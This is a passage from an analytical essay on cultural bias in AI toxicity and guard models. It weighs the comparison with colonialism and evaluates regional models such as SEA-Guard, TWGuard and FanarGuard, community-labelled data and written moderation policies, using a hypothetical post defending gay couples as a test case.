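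This protection isn't reliable, though. Early versions of Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences containing the word "gay", so a site using it could have removed the man's post anyway. A standard that leaves out caste also offers Dalits little protection, even if it protects other minorities. Each foreign norm therefore has to be assessed separately to establish whether it protects local minorities.

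### Shared platforms

A post on a global platform can have readers in Lagos, Lyon and Jakarta, and the platform has to decide whether to show it to them. Showing every post is also a rule, and it suits people who enjoy abuse. Some standard has to apply, the argument goes, so calling it an imposition is no objection. Gabriel accepts part of this. He doubts that advanced AI can be neatly divided into national versions, and compares it to the internet, whose original design still shapes how it works despite many governments' efforts to adapt it.

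Needing a rule doesn't justify any particular rule, however, or excuse a platform from consulting the people who will live under it. Many toxicity models are also used on separate sites rather than one shared platform. The comment section of a Nairobi newspaper doesn't need the same standard as one in Lyon, and both used Perspective's standard only because a single model was cheaper to build. Global platforms can also vary their standards by country, since they can hide a post in one and show it in another.

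The technical reasons for having a single standard are also getting weaker. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that leading guard systems still relied mainly on a list of violations fixed during training, and proposes a model that adapts to the customer's rules. A platform could still write those rules in California and apply them everywhere. But if a forum in Jakarta forbade disrespect towards elders and the model failed to flag a comment that dropped an honorific, it would be wrong by the forum's own standard.

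## The comparison with colonialism

Some critics go beyond saying that toxicity models impose foreign norms, and compare the way Western companies govern speech in Asia, Africa and Latin America to colonial rule. The comparison is now common in writing about technology. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists five books published since 2022 with "empire" or "empires" in their titles and calls this language almost unavoidable. Being common doesn't make the comparison accurate, and writers often mean different things by it.

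### Colonial rule and coloniality

Under colonial rule, one country seizes another's territory, exploits its land and labour, and controls its institutions. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, distinguish this from coloniality, the patterns of power that began under colonial rule and have outlasted it. They draw on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who located these patterns in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge.

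Bangladesh shows the difference between colonialism and coloniality. The East India Company and then the British government ruled Bengal for almost two centuries, until 1947. Britain no longer governs Bangladesh, but if a Bangladeshi needs English to read a website's rules, a decolonial theorist would call that coloniality.

Writers use the comparison with colonialism to make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a company behaves like a colonial power, for example that Facebook treats Bangladeshis much as a colonial government did. The second is that colonial history caused a present problem, for example that software handles Bengali badly because of British rule. A company could behave like a colonial power in a country that was never colonised, and colonial history could explain a gap in a company's data even if the company behaved well.

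### Four accounts of technology and colonialism

Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, focus mostly on who makes decisions about AI and who is harmed by it. They describe three forms of algorithmic coloniality. Algorithmic oppression is the unjust treatment of some groups by automated systems, such as hate speech detectors that label Black and queer slang as toxic. Algorithmic exploitation covers badly paid data labelling and the testing of products on people with little legal protection. For example, Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there, and planned to use them later in Britain and the United States. Algorithmic dispossession occurs when a minority gains control over rules or assets in a way that harms the majority, as when rich countries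 write the ethical guidelines for AI.

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) is more concerned with dependence on foreign companies. She argues that governments drove traditional colonialism by force, whereas corporations now seek similar control by selling technology as the solution to social problems. She quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, leaving local programmers to write add-ons. Birhane objects to a business model in which a few large companies impose their values and crowd out alternatives, not to Western AI as such, so she would presumably object less to a Western model that a Lagos newspaper could inspect and alter.

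The sociologist Michael Kwet sees ownership of infrastructure as the central issue. Statewatch's *The new issue of Race and Class* quotes the abstract of his 2019 article, which proposes that the United States is "reinventing colonialism in the Global South" through digital technology. ("Global South" is a loose name for Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia.) His later essay, *Digital colonialism*, defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. He compares undersea cables and server farms to railways and heavy machinery, data to raw materials, and poorly paid annotators and moderators to colonial labourers. His account is the most literal of the four because it includes state power. He points to American technology companies' co-operation with the National Security Agency, which has spied on countries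 in the Global South.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019) that the methods and scale of dispossession have changed since historical colonialism, but the motive is still to acquire territory and resources that capital can turn into profit. In their account of data colonialism, the new territory is social life, which companies record and measure. This applies to everyone with a phone, and their *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (2025) extends the idea to developments in the American government. Data colonialism therefore can't explain why a toxicity model serves a commenter in Chennai worse than one in Ohio, since companies collect data from both.

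A critic who cites all four to support one charge of "colonialism" is combining complaints that can be true separately. A model could have fair rules but run on servers its users can't control, or run on local servers but apply rules from California.

### Facebook users in Bangladesh

*Decolonizing Content Moderation* (Shahid and Vashistha, 2023) is the fullest attempt to apply the comparison to moderation. It is based on interviews with 19 Bangladeshis whom Facebook had penalised. Many of them saw Facebook's single set of community standards as a way of enforcing Western power. One compared the company to colonisers who profit "by taking away from us without giving anything in return". Others compared its appeals process to colonial bureaucracies that ordinary people couldn't reach, and one man recovered his account only through an acquaintance who worked at Facebook.

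Some of the removals they described do look like clashes of norms. A university teacher photographed village children swimming naked in a river, as they usually do, and Facebook removed the pictures as child nudity. Facebook also removed a 90,000-member group for medical emergencies after judging that posts asking for blood donors breached privacy by including phone numbers. Members had posted the numbers so that donors could call.

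Other removals have little to do with Western values. A student asked who wanted to burn effigies of the semester, and a friend replied, "Will burn tomorrow". Facebook removed the reply for inciting violence, though American students also joke about burning things. It also removed a man's comment introducing himself as a former science student, apparently because he had left out a space in "3.Science" and the software took it for an unsafe web address. Even the rule on child nudity is an uncertain example of imposing Western values, since Facebook would presumably remove the same photograph if a parent in Ohio posted it.

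The participants also disagreed about what they wanted. One thought it was Islamophobic to remove his post about the Quran, while secular participants complained that Facebook left up threats from Islamists and removed fair criticism of Islam. Several suspected that political parties or government agencies were reporting critics' posts to get the critics penalised. If they were right, powerful Bangladeshis were using Facebook's system for their own purposes, and a stricter version of local norms could have made matters worse for the critics.

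All but one of the participants were men, all had degrees, six lived abroad, and Facebook had penalised them all. Their accounts show how some educated Bangladeshis understand moderation, but not how often Facebook enforces a Western norm. Shahid and Vashistha also note that Western users share many of these complaints, including poor explanations and the suspicion that no human is involved. The study is nevertheless a standard reference. Digital Rights Foundation's *One Size Fits All* (2026), from Pakistan, cites it as finding that Facebook enforces a distinctly Western idea of ethics.

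### The supply chain behind the models

To study how people build moderation tools, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua for *Think Outside the Data*. Some of the specialists had worked at Meta, TikTok or OpenAI. A Swahili researcher said that Perspective applied an "American scale". The researcher's examples were that calling someone "dawg" is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, and that calling someone fat is an insult in America but a compliment in Africa. The study gives no scores for these words, so this is one researcher's impression of the model.

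The interviews contain better evidence about data. Academics who wanted to build their own detectors couldn't get enough posts to train them because the platforms had restricted access. TikTok offered its research tool only to people in the United States and Europe. Reddit closed off its public data and soon afterwards made a deal that let OpenAI train on it. A Quechua linguist said that when her group asked Google to work with Quechua speakers, Google suggested that they volunteer. Meanwhile, companies were training models on Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are among the few large sources of written Quechua.

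Coloniality explains the shortage of suitable training text in Quechua. Spanish rule suppressed the language, and churches translated religious works into it to spread Christianity. Centuries later, those works make up much of the available training text, although they contain little that would help a model recognise an insult on Facebook.

In *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such inequality in research on natural language processing (NLP). They sorted about 58,000 papers by the authors' institutions and compared the stages of building a system. South America and Africa have 16.4% of the world's internet users, but produced 0.33% and 0.28% of the papers on new models and methods. None of the 97 papers on deploying systems came from South America, Africa or the Middle East. Held and colleagues conclude that inequality along colonial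 lines grows as the work moves from raw text to finished products.

The count supports the claim about inequality better than the claim about its cause. Poor countries can afford fewer researchers and computers whatever their history, and the shares don't adjust for wealth. The sample of papers on labelled data came from a single conference, which a European association runs and has held outside Europe only once. China, which produced 29.4% of the papers on models, doesn't fit easily into a division between colonisers and colonised. Together with the United States, it accounted for over half of the papers on models that mentioned using the specialised chips modern AI depends on.

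### Comparing the features

The likeness is stronger for some parts of a toxicity model than for others, and it depends on who is using the model:

| | Under colonial rule | With toxicity models | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Officials answerable to another country | A foreign company on a global platform; the customer with some guard models | Close on global platforms, loose elsewhere |
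| Whose categories | The rulers' | Often the developers' | Close in who chooses, loose in what they choose |
| Who does the labour | Local people, often under compulsion | Paid workers, many in poorer countries | Loose |
| Who profits | The ruling country and its companies | Platforms, mostly indirectly | Loose |
| Who can refuse | Hardly anyone, without risking punishment | A newspaper easily, a Facebook user at some cost | Absent for newspapers, loose for users |
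| Force and territory | Conquest and foreign government | None | Absent |

Shahid and Vashistha's participants felt that they had no voice in shaping Facebook's standards, and likened them to the legal system that Bangladesh inherited from Britain, in which commands came from the top. The comparison is apt for how the rules are made, but Facebook's penalties are much lighter, because it could suspend a man's account for a week but could not imprison him.

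Colonial categories and those in American companies' hate speech rules are alike mainly in that Indians had little influence over them. The choices themselves differed, since British censuses in India recorded caste in great detail, while many of the companies' rules left it out. Dalits who object to this omission are therefore asking for a category that colonial officials were eager to use.

On labour, Kwet reports that a content moderator in India could earn as little as $3,500 a year, up from $1,400. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes people in the Philippines and Kenya reviewing distressing posts under insecure conditions while following guidelines developed largely in the Global North. Mohamed and colleagues call data labelling a complicated case because it also brings income and flexible work. Low pay isn't inevitable. Shahid and colleagues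 mention Karya, an Indian non-profit that pays its annotators nearly 20 times the local minimum wage.

The complaint about labour is also hard to reconcile with the one about categories. If many of Perspective's annotators lived in the Global South, their work more closely resembles colonial labour, but the model then learned partly from non-Western judgements of what is rude. Both complaints can hold only if the annotators had to apply someone else's standard, and Jigsaw's short definition left them plenty of room to apply their own.

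The comparison is weak on profit, at least for Perspective, which was free. Jigsaw's use of customers' comments as training data resembles the extraction of data that Couldry and Mejias describe. But Jigsaw had collected too few comments from speakers of Bengali and Swahili to serve them well.

Held and colleagues treat refusal as central, describing coloniality in language technology as a situation in which people are subject to systems they can neither change nor reject. By that test, a Delhi newspaper that could switch off Perspective at any time was never in a colonial position, though its readers had less choice. Facebook users can leave, but in a country where most people's contacts and customers are on Facebook, leaving may mean losing a business. One of the Bangladeshi participants sold goods through a Facebook page and said a month's restriction had cost his family badly needed income.

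### Neglect or control

A colonial government took control of its colonies to get something it wanted from them, whereas many of the errors in toxicity models seem to have arisen because companies paid too little attention to a place. A specialist who had worked at Meta told Shahid and colleagues that its safety team put the United States first because most of the revenue came from Western markets. Shahid and colleagues also cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, home to about 10% of its users. That is roughly 60 times as much per American user as per user in the rest of the world, which includes Germany and France.

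Critics can reply that neglect and control often go together, since colonial governments also neglected the people they ruled. A company that owns a platform, sets its rules and denies researchers its data has taken control, even if it spends almost nothing on looking after the platform. This reply is convincing for Facebook, where Meta earned money from Bangladeshi users but launched a Bengali hate speech classifier only in 2020. It is less convincing for a standalone tool like Perspective, which didn't control anyone's access to anything.

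If colonial history, and not just commercial neglect, explains which languages fare worst, models should do worse on the languages of former colonies than on other languages with similar revenue and similar amounts of text. Nobody appears to have tested this properly, and the rough evidence is mixed. Turkish came last in the large test on random tweets, although Turkey was the centre of an empire and never a European colony. Perspective's eighteen languages included Hindi and Indonesian but not Finnish, Greek or Thai. Shahid and colleagues blame some errors on software designed for English, which wrongly divides long words such as the Quechua "rimanqakuma" ("they will definitely speak"). But Finnish and Turkish also build long words from many parts, so this problem isn't specific to the languages of former colonies.

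The list included Swedish, with about ten million speakers, but left out Bengali, with about 230 million. Sweden's wealth is the obvious commercial reason. A critic could answer that colonial rule helped to make Bangladesh poorer than Sweden, and Mohamed and colleagues cite empirical work connecting today's economic inequality with colonial activity. That may well be true, but it's a claim about economic history that testing a toxicity model couldn't settle.

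Comparing languages within one country gives clearer evidence of a colonial cause. Peruvians use both Spanish and Quechua, but Perspective supported Spanish and not Quechua. Spanish has more speakers, more text and more commercial value, but it has these advantages in Peru because of the conquest. Indians tweeting in English similarly benefited from a model built for English speakers elsewhere. Colonial history can explain why people in one country get better service in a European language than in their own, even when no one at the company intends it.

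### Conquest, choice and local power

The absence of conquest is a strong objection to Kwet's more literal version of the comparison. Colonial armies killed people and colonial governments jailed those who resisted, and calling a badly calibrated classifier "colonial" can make that history sound milder than it was. Mohamed and colleagues can reply that coloniality is defined as what remains after foreign rule has ended. This reply meets the objection but makes their claim harder to test, because almost any inequality between a rich country and a former colony could then count as evidence for it.

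Governments in the Global South also have powers that colonies lacked. India's 2021 internet rules require large platforms to appoint local officers to handle complaints. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because they thought it neglected their interests. Shahid and colleagues reply that American industry lobbies oppose such laws. They also say that governments often resort to censorship when platforms fail to act, so these powers may do little for a government's critics.

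Elswah and colleagues add that applying the same rules worldwide helps platforms resist outside interference. A Bangladeshi dissident may have reason to prefer a distant company's standard to one that local officials can influence. The colonial comparison can obscure this benefit, because a government that wants to silence critics can present its demands as resistance to foreign rule.

Local elites can also benefit from these systems. Shahid and colleagues cite research on the Tigray war, in which moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced how ethnic hate speech was labelled, while those from minorities had little say. The comparison with colonialism can accommodate such cases, since colonial governments also ruled through local chiefs, landlords and clerks. But they weaken any version of it that divides the world into Western oppressors and everyone else.

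Chinese models create a similar difficulty for the comparison, since Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes from outside the West and also handled Arabic and romanised Hindi badly. Kwet argues that the United States is still the dominant power, citing figures that give American firms 76% of profits in software and services and Chinese firms 10%, but these figures cover the whole industry rather than moderation. Mohamed and colleagues offer a better reply by quoting the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that developing countries will become economically dependent on whichever of China or the United States supplies their AI. But that describes dependence on any powerful supplier, and European colonial history explains little of it.

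Radiya-Dixit and Christin object that the term "Global South" can itself stereotype the people it covers. Mohamed and colleagues also warn decolonial writers against simple oppositions such as "West and the rest". The Swahili researcher's remark about Perspective illustrates this risk, because it corrects an American assumption about the word "fat" with a generalisation about the whole of Africa. A Bangladeshi participant warned Facebook against treating India as a model for all of South Asia. Tanzanian specialists told Shahid and colleagues that their Kenyan counterparts got more attention because technology companies had offices in Kenya.

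When the subject is who owns data centres, defenders of the term can reasonably say that they need a name for countries that share a weak position in the industry, and that "non-Western" is no more precise. But that shared position is a poor reason to expect Kenyans, Peruvians and Bangladeshis to find the same words offensive.

### What the comparison adds to a charge of unequal power

A critic could object that a few rich companies make decisions for people who can't influence them, without mentioning colonialism. This simpler objection covers most of the harms described here. It also covers Germans whose tweets Perspective scored as too toxic, whom the colonial comparison leaves out, and speakers of African-American English, whom Held and colleagues can include only by adding the idea of "internal colonialism", meaning colonial domination of a group within a country's own borders.

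Most of the remedies that decolonial critics propose can also be justified on grounds of fairness or accuracy, without the concept of coloniality. Shahid and colleagues want platforms to share data with vetted researchers, as European law already requires of the largest ones, and to publish precision and recall for each language. They also call for governments to require local moderators and for researchers in poorer countries to get more computing power.

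The comparison adds a reason to ask where a model's training text came from. A developer who cared only about accuracy would use a colonial-era Quechua Bible if it improved the model's scores. A decolonial critic might object because churches used such texts as tools of control, and might want Quechua speakers to decide whether a model should be trained on them. Shahid and colleagues recommend guidelines by Indigenous researchers that could help developers avoid these sources.

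The comparison with colonialism also gives more weight to who owns language technology and whether communities want it. If the only problem is that Quechua speakers get a worse service than Spanish speakers, the remedy is a better Quechua model, whoever owns it. Held and colleagues point out that many communities don't want language technology at all, particularly if an outside power controls it, and say that researchers should begin by asking them. Concern about unequal service could lead to the same advice, but the history of outsiders collecting and standardising colonised peoples' languages makes the case for it much stronger.

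Refusing a toxicity model harms some members of a community more than others. If a community's leaders turned down a Quechua model, people abused in Quechua would have to rely on human moderators, and the platform might not employ any who could read the language.

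## Whose standard a toxicity model should follow

A community that accepts a toxicity model still has to decide what the model should treat as toxic. Some researchers propose a common minimum standard based on human rights. Others build a model for each region, or try to predict how a particular community would judge a post. In a newer approach, whoever deploys the model writes a policy defining toxicity for it to apply. A platform can combine these approaches, but each lets different people decide what counts as toxic.

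### A common minimum based on human rights

Gabriel proposed avoiding value imposition by looking for an "overlapping consensus", meaning principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept. Prabhakaran and colleagues, including Gabriel, argue in a paper on human rights and AI that human rights are a particularly promising candidate. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, included representatives of China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as the Western powers. A larger group of countries, many newly independent, influenced the two treaties that followed in 1966. Prabhakaran and colleagues also cite evidence that African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions of thought all give such rights some support, and they note that people claimed these rights during the Arab Spring and in indigenous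 movements.

Critics such as Samuel Moyn argue that the language of rights neglects collective goods and the fair distribution of wealth. Prabhakaran and colleagues largely concede this, and reply that respecting human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. Relativists object that what one society regards as a violation may be lawful in another. The researchers respond with Jack Donnelly's idea of "relative universality". Donnelly defends the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a minimal response to values that many cultures share and to threats that modern institutions pose everywhere. Other critics call human rights neo-imperialist. The researchers agree that Western governments have used rights claims strategically, but point out that people have also used them against authoritarian governments and foreign intervention. People from the Global South also helped to build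 the institutions that enforce human rights.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human rights are simply Western. It is a weaker answer to the argument about imposition, because somebody has to interpret the rights. If a company in California decides what freedom from discrimination means for a joke in Tamil, Tamil speakers still have no say in the decision.

A minimum of this kind also gives little guidance on ordinary rudeness. The declaration protects free expression and forbids discrimination. One of the 1966 treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, obliges governments to ban national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Neither helps a newspaper decide whether to publish an insult such as "you moron". Among the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied, hateful tweets made up only about 29% of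 the hateful or offensive ones in French, and 5% in Portuguese, so even a minimum that covered every hateful tweet would leave the rest undecided.

Prabhakaran and colleagues would probably accept this limit, because they see rights as a baseline to which developers can add values for particular places. They also draw on the United Nations' 2011 principles for business, under which companies must identify, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights. Before using a toxicity model in Tamil Nadu, a platform would therefore have to find out whose posts the model will wrongly remove there and whose abuse it will miss.

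### Models built for one region

Several teams have built guard models for particular regions. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, cover eight languages used in Southeast Asia, while Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, concentrate on Taiwan. At the chipmaker NVIDIA, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, adapted an English data set for eight other languages, and *IndicGuard* extends that data to ten Indian languages. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, made a filter for Arabic and English at a research institute in Qatar. A regional model sounds like one that learned from local people, but machines did much of the work:

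| Model | Where the text came from | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard | Language models wrote it | Language models; 32 native speakers checked a sample |
| TWGuard | Taiwanese chats and forum posts, plus machine-written unsafe requests | People, after American moderation services had picked out likely cases |
| CultureGuard | English safety data, partly rewritten by a language model, then machine-translated | Mostly the original English labels, which language models checked |
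| IndicGuard | NVIDIA's data, machine-translated | Mostly the labels that came with the data |
| FanarGuard | Public safety data and machine-written questions and answers | Language models; three people judged the cultural test |

For SEA-Guard, a language model wrote requests about 53 cultural topics, such as food, festivals and politics, in the role of a person of a given age, sex and country. The researchers included the country because neighbouring countries can differ on details. For example, a Buddhist bathing ritual comes at the start of the Songkran festival in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand.

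A language model then judged each request ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1). The average decided the label, which was "safe" below 0.33, "harmful" above 0.66 and "sensitive" in between. Five "safe" and five "harmful" judgements would average 0.5, so the request would be labelled "sensitive" although none of the judgements had been "sensitive". The labels therefore partly reflect how consistent the language model was, which may have little to do with how much Thais or Filipinos disagree.

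The native speakers, all graduate students, checked 100 examples each and judged about 92% of the labels correct. That is reassuring about gross errors, but they saw only 3,200 examples in total, from a collection of 870,000 per language, and only two of the speakers were Thai and two Filipino.

The largest SEA-Guard model outperformed every general guard model on a test of cultural safety, though its lead varied widely. In the harder part of the test, which covers requests to generate content, it scored 61.7% in Southeast Asian languages on a measure close to average precision. OpenAI's moderation service scored 40.3%, the larger Qwen3Guard 47.6%, and the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma, which is more than twice the size of SEA-Guard, 59.4%. Some of SEA-Guard's developers had also created the test. When Tasawong and colleagues added general safety data to the training, the model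 got worse at cultural cases, so developers may have to choose between general and cultural safety.

TWGuard made the most use of local people. Chu and colleagues started with chats between Taiwanese users and an AI assistant, and with posts from PTT, a popular Taiwanese bulletin board. They used Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service to find suspicious texts, and at least two annotators judged each one. But Chu and colleagues took the harmless examples from texts with low scores, so a Taiwanese insult that both American services missed could enter the training data as harmless. The annotators also worked with the categories of Meta's Llama Guard, so they decided what counted as hate in Taiwan but not which kinds of harm to look for.

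The results look excellent. The test contained 665 requests, of which 133 were unsafe:

| Model | Unsafe requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, from which TWGuard was trained | 75 of 133 | 14 of 532 |
| TWGuard | 125 of 133 | 1 of 532 |

About 69% of the unsafe requests that Llama Guard missed were rhetorical questions in a style typical of Taiwanese internet slang, in which the writer pretends to ask for gossip. TWGuard's training data included many such questions, because it came from the same collection as the test. About half of the unsafe examples in that collection were machine-written variations on harmless requests. On ToxicChat, an independent set of real conversations with AI, TWGuard's F1 score was 0.645 and Llama Guard's was 0.538. TWGuard scored 0.965 on its own data. Training on Taiwanese text evidently did not hurt TWGuard's performance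 on other data, but its near-perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on new Taiwanese data.

The evidence for IndicGuard is weaker. Its developers translated NVIDIA's data with Google Translate and kept the existing labels. IndicGuard's average F1 was 0.88, compared with 0.82 for CultureGuard, the only other guard model tested. Of the ten Indian languages, CultureGuard's training data included only Hindi, but IndicGuard's lead was almost as large in Hindi as in the others. However, the test data came from the same translated collection as IndicGuard's training data.

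*IndicGuard* also reports results on XSTest, a set of 450 requests used to check whether a system refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words. The model reportedly flagged none of the harmless requests and missed 41% of the unsafe ones. These percentages are consistent only if the developers counted one request as harmless and 449 as unsafe, but XSTest has 250 harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones. The model flagged 263 requests in all. If the developers used the standard set, at least 63 of those were harmless, so the reported false-positive rate of zero can't be right.

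CultureGuard shows how a method meant to add local culture can remove local disagreement. A language model rewrote English examples for each target culture, so that a request for a joke about Jews became one about Sikhs. Joshi and colleagues then discarded every rewritten example whose safety label no longer matched the English original. This removed botched rewrites, but also any case in which moving a remark to India had changed whether it was offensive, and a model could have learned a different standard from those cases. Cultural rewriting raised the average F1 across eight tests to only 82.8, from 81.7 with plain translation.

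FanarGuard is designed to learn a different standard. It scores each answer from an AI assistant from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and, separately, for fit with Arab culture. For example, a cheerful reply that frog meat is a safe delicacy would be harmless by most standards but could conflict with dietary rules in many Arab societies. Operators can set a different threshold for each score. Fatehkia and colleagues took their topics from complaints by users of Fanar, an Arabic AI assistant. According to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), FanarGuard is now part of the wider Fanar system.

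To test FanarGuard's cultural score, three people rated 1,448 answers. The filter's scores differed from the people's average by 0.79 points, while each person's ratings differed from the average of the other two by 0.80. These figures don't quite show that the filter matches a human judge, because an average of three people is less noisy than an average of two and so easier to predict. On a measure of consistency, people scored 0.64 against one another and the filter scored 0.54.

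The greatest weakness of regional models is that somebody must choose whose norms represent the region. Fatehkia and colleagues define their standard as the norms "widely" recognised in Arab societies, and say that they don't aim to represent variation among Arab communities. The harmlessness and cultural scores also overlap, because the language models that judged harmlessness were told to consider Arab culture and Islamic values too. An operator who ignored the cultural score would still apply part of the cultural standard.

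### Predicting a community's judgement

Another approach is to ask the people a text is about. *ModelCitizens* contains 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each post, and members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. The researchers treated the members' judgement as correct and measured how often various models matched it.

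Perspective matched the members on 58.6% of the test posts. About 60% of the posts in the collection were harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have done about as well. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the general models, reached 69.7%. A small Llama model that the researchers trained on members' labels reached 75.2%, but the choice of labels explains only part of that improvement:

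| Labels used to train the Llama model | Match with members' judgement |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' labels | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders together | 74.9% |
| Members' labels | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on posts of this kind, even when outsiders labelled them. Replacing outsiders' labels with members' labels added 2.9 points, or about 19 of the 669 test posts. Results with members' labels and with the combined majority's labels differed by two posts. These results are a reason to include members of the group but give little support for excluding everyone else.

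All the annotators lived in the United States, and language models wrote the posts, so the figures can't show how well the method would work for Dalits or Nigerian Christians. The researchers also acknowledge that a group's average hides the differing views within it.

*Seeing Hate Differently* (Cai and Zafarani, 2025) goes further by trying to predict each person's judgement from their background. It uses ratings that Lee and colleagues collected in five English-speaking countries, along with eight traits of each annotator, such as nationality, religion and sex. Prediction is difficult because traits interact. Being Buddhist may affect a Singaporean's judgement differently from an American's, and the data cover only 1,064 people for about 91 million possible combinations of traits.

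Their method therefore groups people by every combination of their traits. A Singaporean Buddhist woman belongs to seven groups: Singaporeans, Buddhists, women, the three pairs of those traits, and all three together. The researchers build a table with a row for each group and a column for each post, and fill it in from the labels given by the group's members. They compress each row into a short list of numbers that summarises what the group tends to call hateful. A person's profile, which the researchers call a "hate subspace", is a weighted sum of the lists for all their groups. A classifier uses the profile and the post to predict whether that person would find the post hateful.

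The full method predicted 77.4% of judgements correctly, compared with 76.2% without the profile and 76.4% for the best conventional model. Cai and Zafarani put their average gain over the best competitor at 1.05% and aren't sure that the method captures culture. When they tested two versions of an insult, one aimed at women and the other at men, the model predicted that women would find both more hateful than men would. That may mean that women are more sensitive to insults in general, or that the model hasn't learned whom an insult targets.

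Another of their experiments suggests why the gain was so small. Telling Llama 2, an older language model, about a person's background and beliefs lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 56.8%, while showing it how that person had labelled other posts raised accuracy to 61.5%. Singaporeans in the data also agreed with one another less often than they agreed with Americans, so it would be hard for a model to identify a single Singaporean standard.

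### A policy supplied at the time of use

A model that applies a written policy doesn't have to predict anyone's taste. A forum could change its rules quickly without retraining the model, and its members could read the rules and argue about them, which they can't do with norms that a model has learned from labels.

This works only if the model applies the policy equally well in every language. Testing this would require giving a model the same policy for posts in several languages and comparing its decisions with those of native speakers following that policy. The Taiwanese experiment hints at what researchers might find. It included gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that requires its user to supply a policy. Given Llama Guard's policy, the model flagged 7% of the harmless Taiwanese requests, more than any other model tested. But that policy came from Meta, so the result doesn't show how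 well the model would follow rules written in Taiwan. The guard models' poor results in romanised Hindi are another reason to doubt that a model would apply a policy equally well in every language.

A policy doesn't supply local knowledge either. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tried to supply it separately for comments from South Korea. A language model searched the web and wrote neutral notes explaining the names, memes and sentiments in each comment. Three copies of GPT-4o then used the notes to judge the comment, and if they disagreed, three foreign students decided. In an earlier trial without notes, foreigners had marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive. Most Koreans wouldn't, because the phrase refers to people who helped Japan's colonial government.

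On twelve comments, the notes raised the foreigners' accuracy from 22% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 67% to 92%. On 171 comments, the whole system matched the Korean annotators 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. Both samples are small and hand-picked, and the difference in the larger one is only about twelve comments. Still, the experiment suggests that outsiders can apply a local standard better if someone explains the facts, though it doesn't show whether that standard is a good one.

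The main weakness of written policies is that they give power to whoever deploys the model. That suits a small forum whose members can leave or vote on the rules, but a Bangladeshi Facebook user has no more say than before.

### Speech that most people find offensive

Suppose 70% of people in a country find it offensive to say that gay couples deserve respect, and 5% of the population is gay. A man posts that two men who love each other deserve the same respect as anyone else. Many gay people there depend on posts like this to find one another and to learn that they aren't ill or alone.

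If developers ask five random people to label the post, a majority will call it offensive about 84% of the time. About 77% of such panels will include no gay people, and a single gay member could still be outvoted four to one. A regional model that learned these labels perfectly would remove the post, and testing it against local opinion would show no error. Davani and colleagues warn against basing policy on their ratings from 21 countries. One reason for caution in this case is that ratings measure how many people an opinion offends, but a site also has to consider what happens to those who lose the right to express it.

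FanarGuard comes closest to a real example. Its list of sensitive topics includes homosexuality, and its instructions give the lowest cultural score to answers supporting views that conflict with core cultural or religious values. To create examples of culturally unsuitable answers, Fatehkia and colleagues told language models to reflect Western liberal values, including individual rights and gender equality. If a gay teenager asked an Arabic assistant whether being gay meant he was sick, a reassuring answer could therefore get a low score, and an operator with a strict threshold would block it. It is unclear how often this happens because the published results don't report answers on this topic separately.

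A regional model can also protect gay people. Chu and colleagues point out that requests about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both. Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019. Their test included a question about how many years gay people would take to die out now that they could marry. Llama Guard classified it as safe, while TWGuard flagged it.

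A minimum based on human rights would leave the man's post up, because removing it would restrict his expression and treat gay people unequally. The legal basis for this is not entirely clear. The declaration's list of forbidden grounds for discrimination includes "other status" but doesn't mention sexual orientation, and the 1966 covenant allows governments to restrict speech to protect public morals. The United Nations committee that monitors the covenant has said that such restrictions can't rest on the morals of a single tradition, but governments often reject its interpretations.

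*ModelCitizens* collects labels from the group that a post targets, so its method is hard to apply to this post, which attacks nobody. Gay people would presumably call the post harmless, but religious conservatives might reply that it insults their faith and that they are the community to ask. Somebody would have to choose between the two groups before collecting any labels. Where same-sex relations are a crime, gay people also take a risk by identifying themselves to a company that recruits annotators.

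As a compromise, a model could predict each reader's judgement, so that a site hides the post only from people likely to object to it. The man could still write it and other gay people could still read it. But the site would need to know or infer its users' religion and perhaps their sexuality, and the police might demand those records.

If the model follows a written policy, whether his post is allowed depends on where he posts it. A forum for gay users could allow it and a conservative newspaper could forbid it, which seems tolerable as long as both exist. If nearly everyone in the country uses one platform, its policy becomes the standard for the whole country.

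### Caste abuse that the majority tolerates

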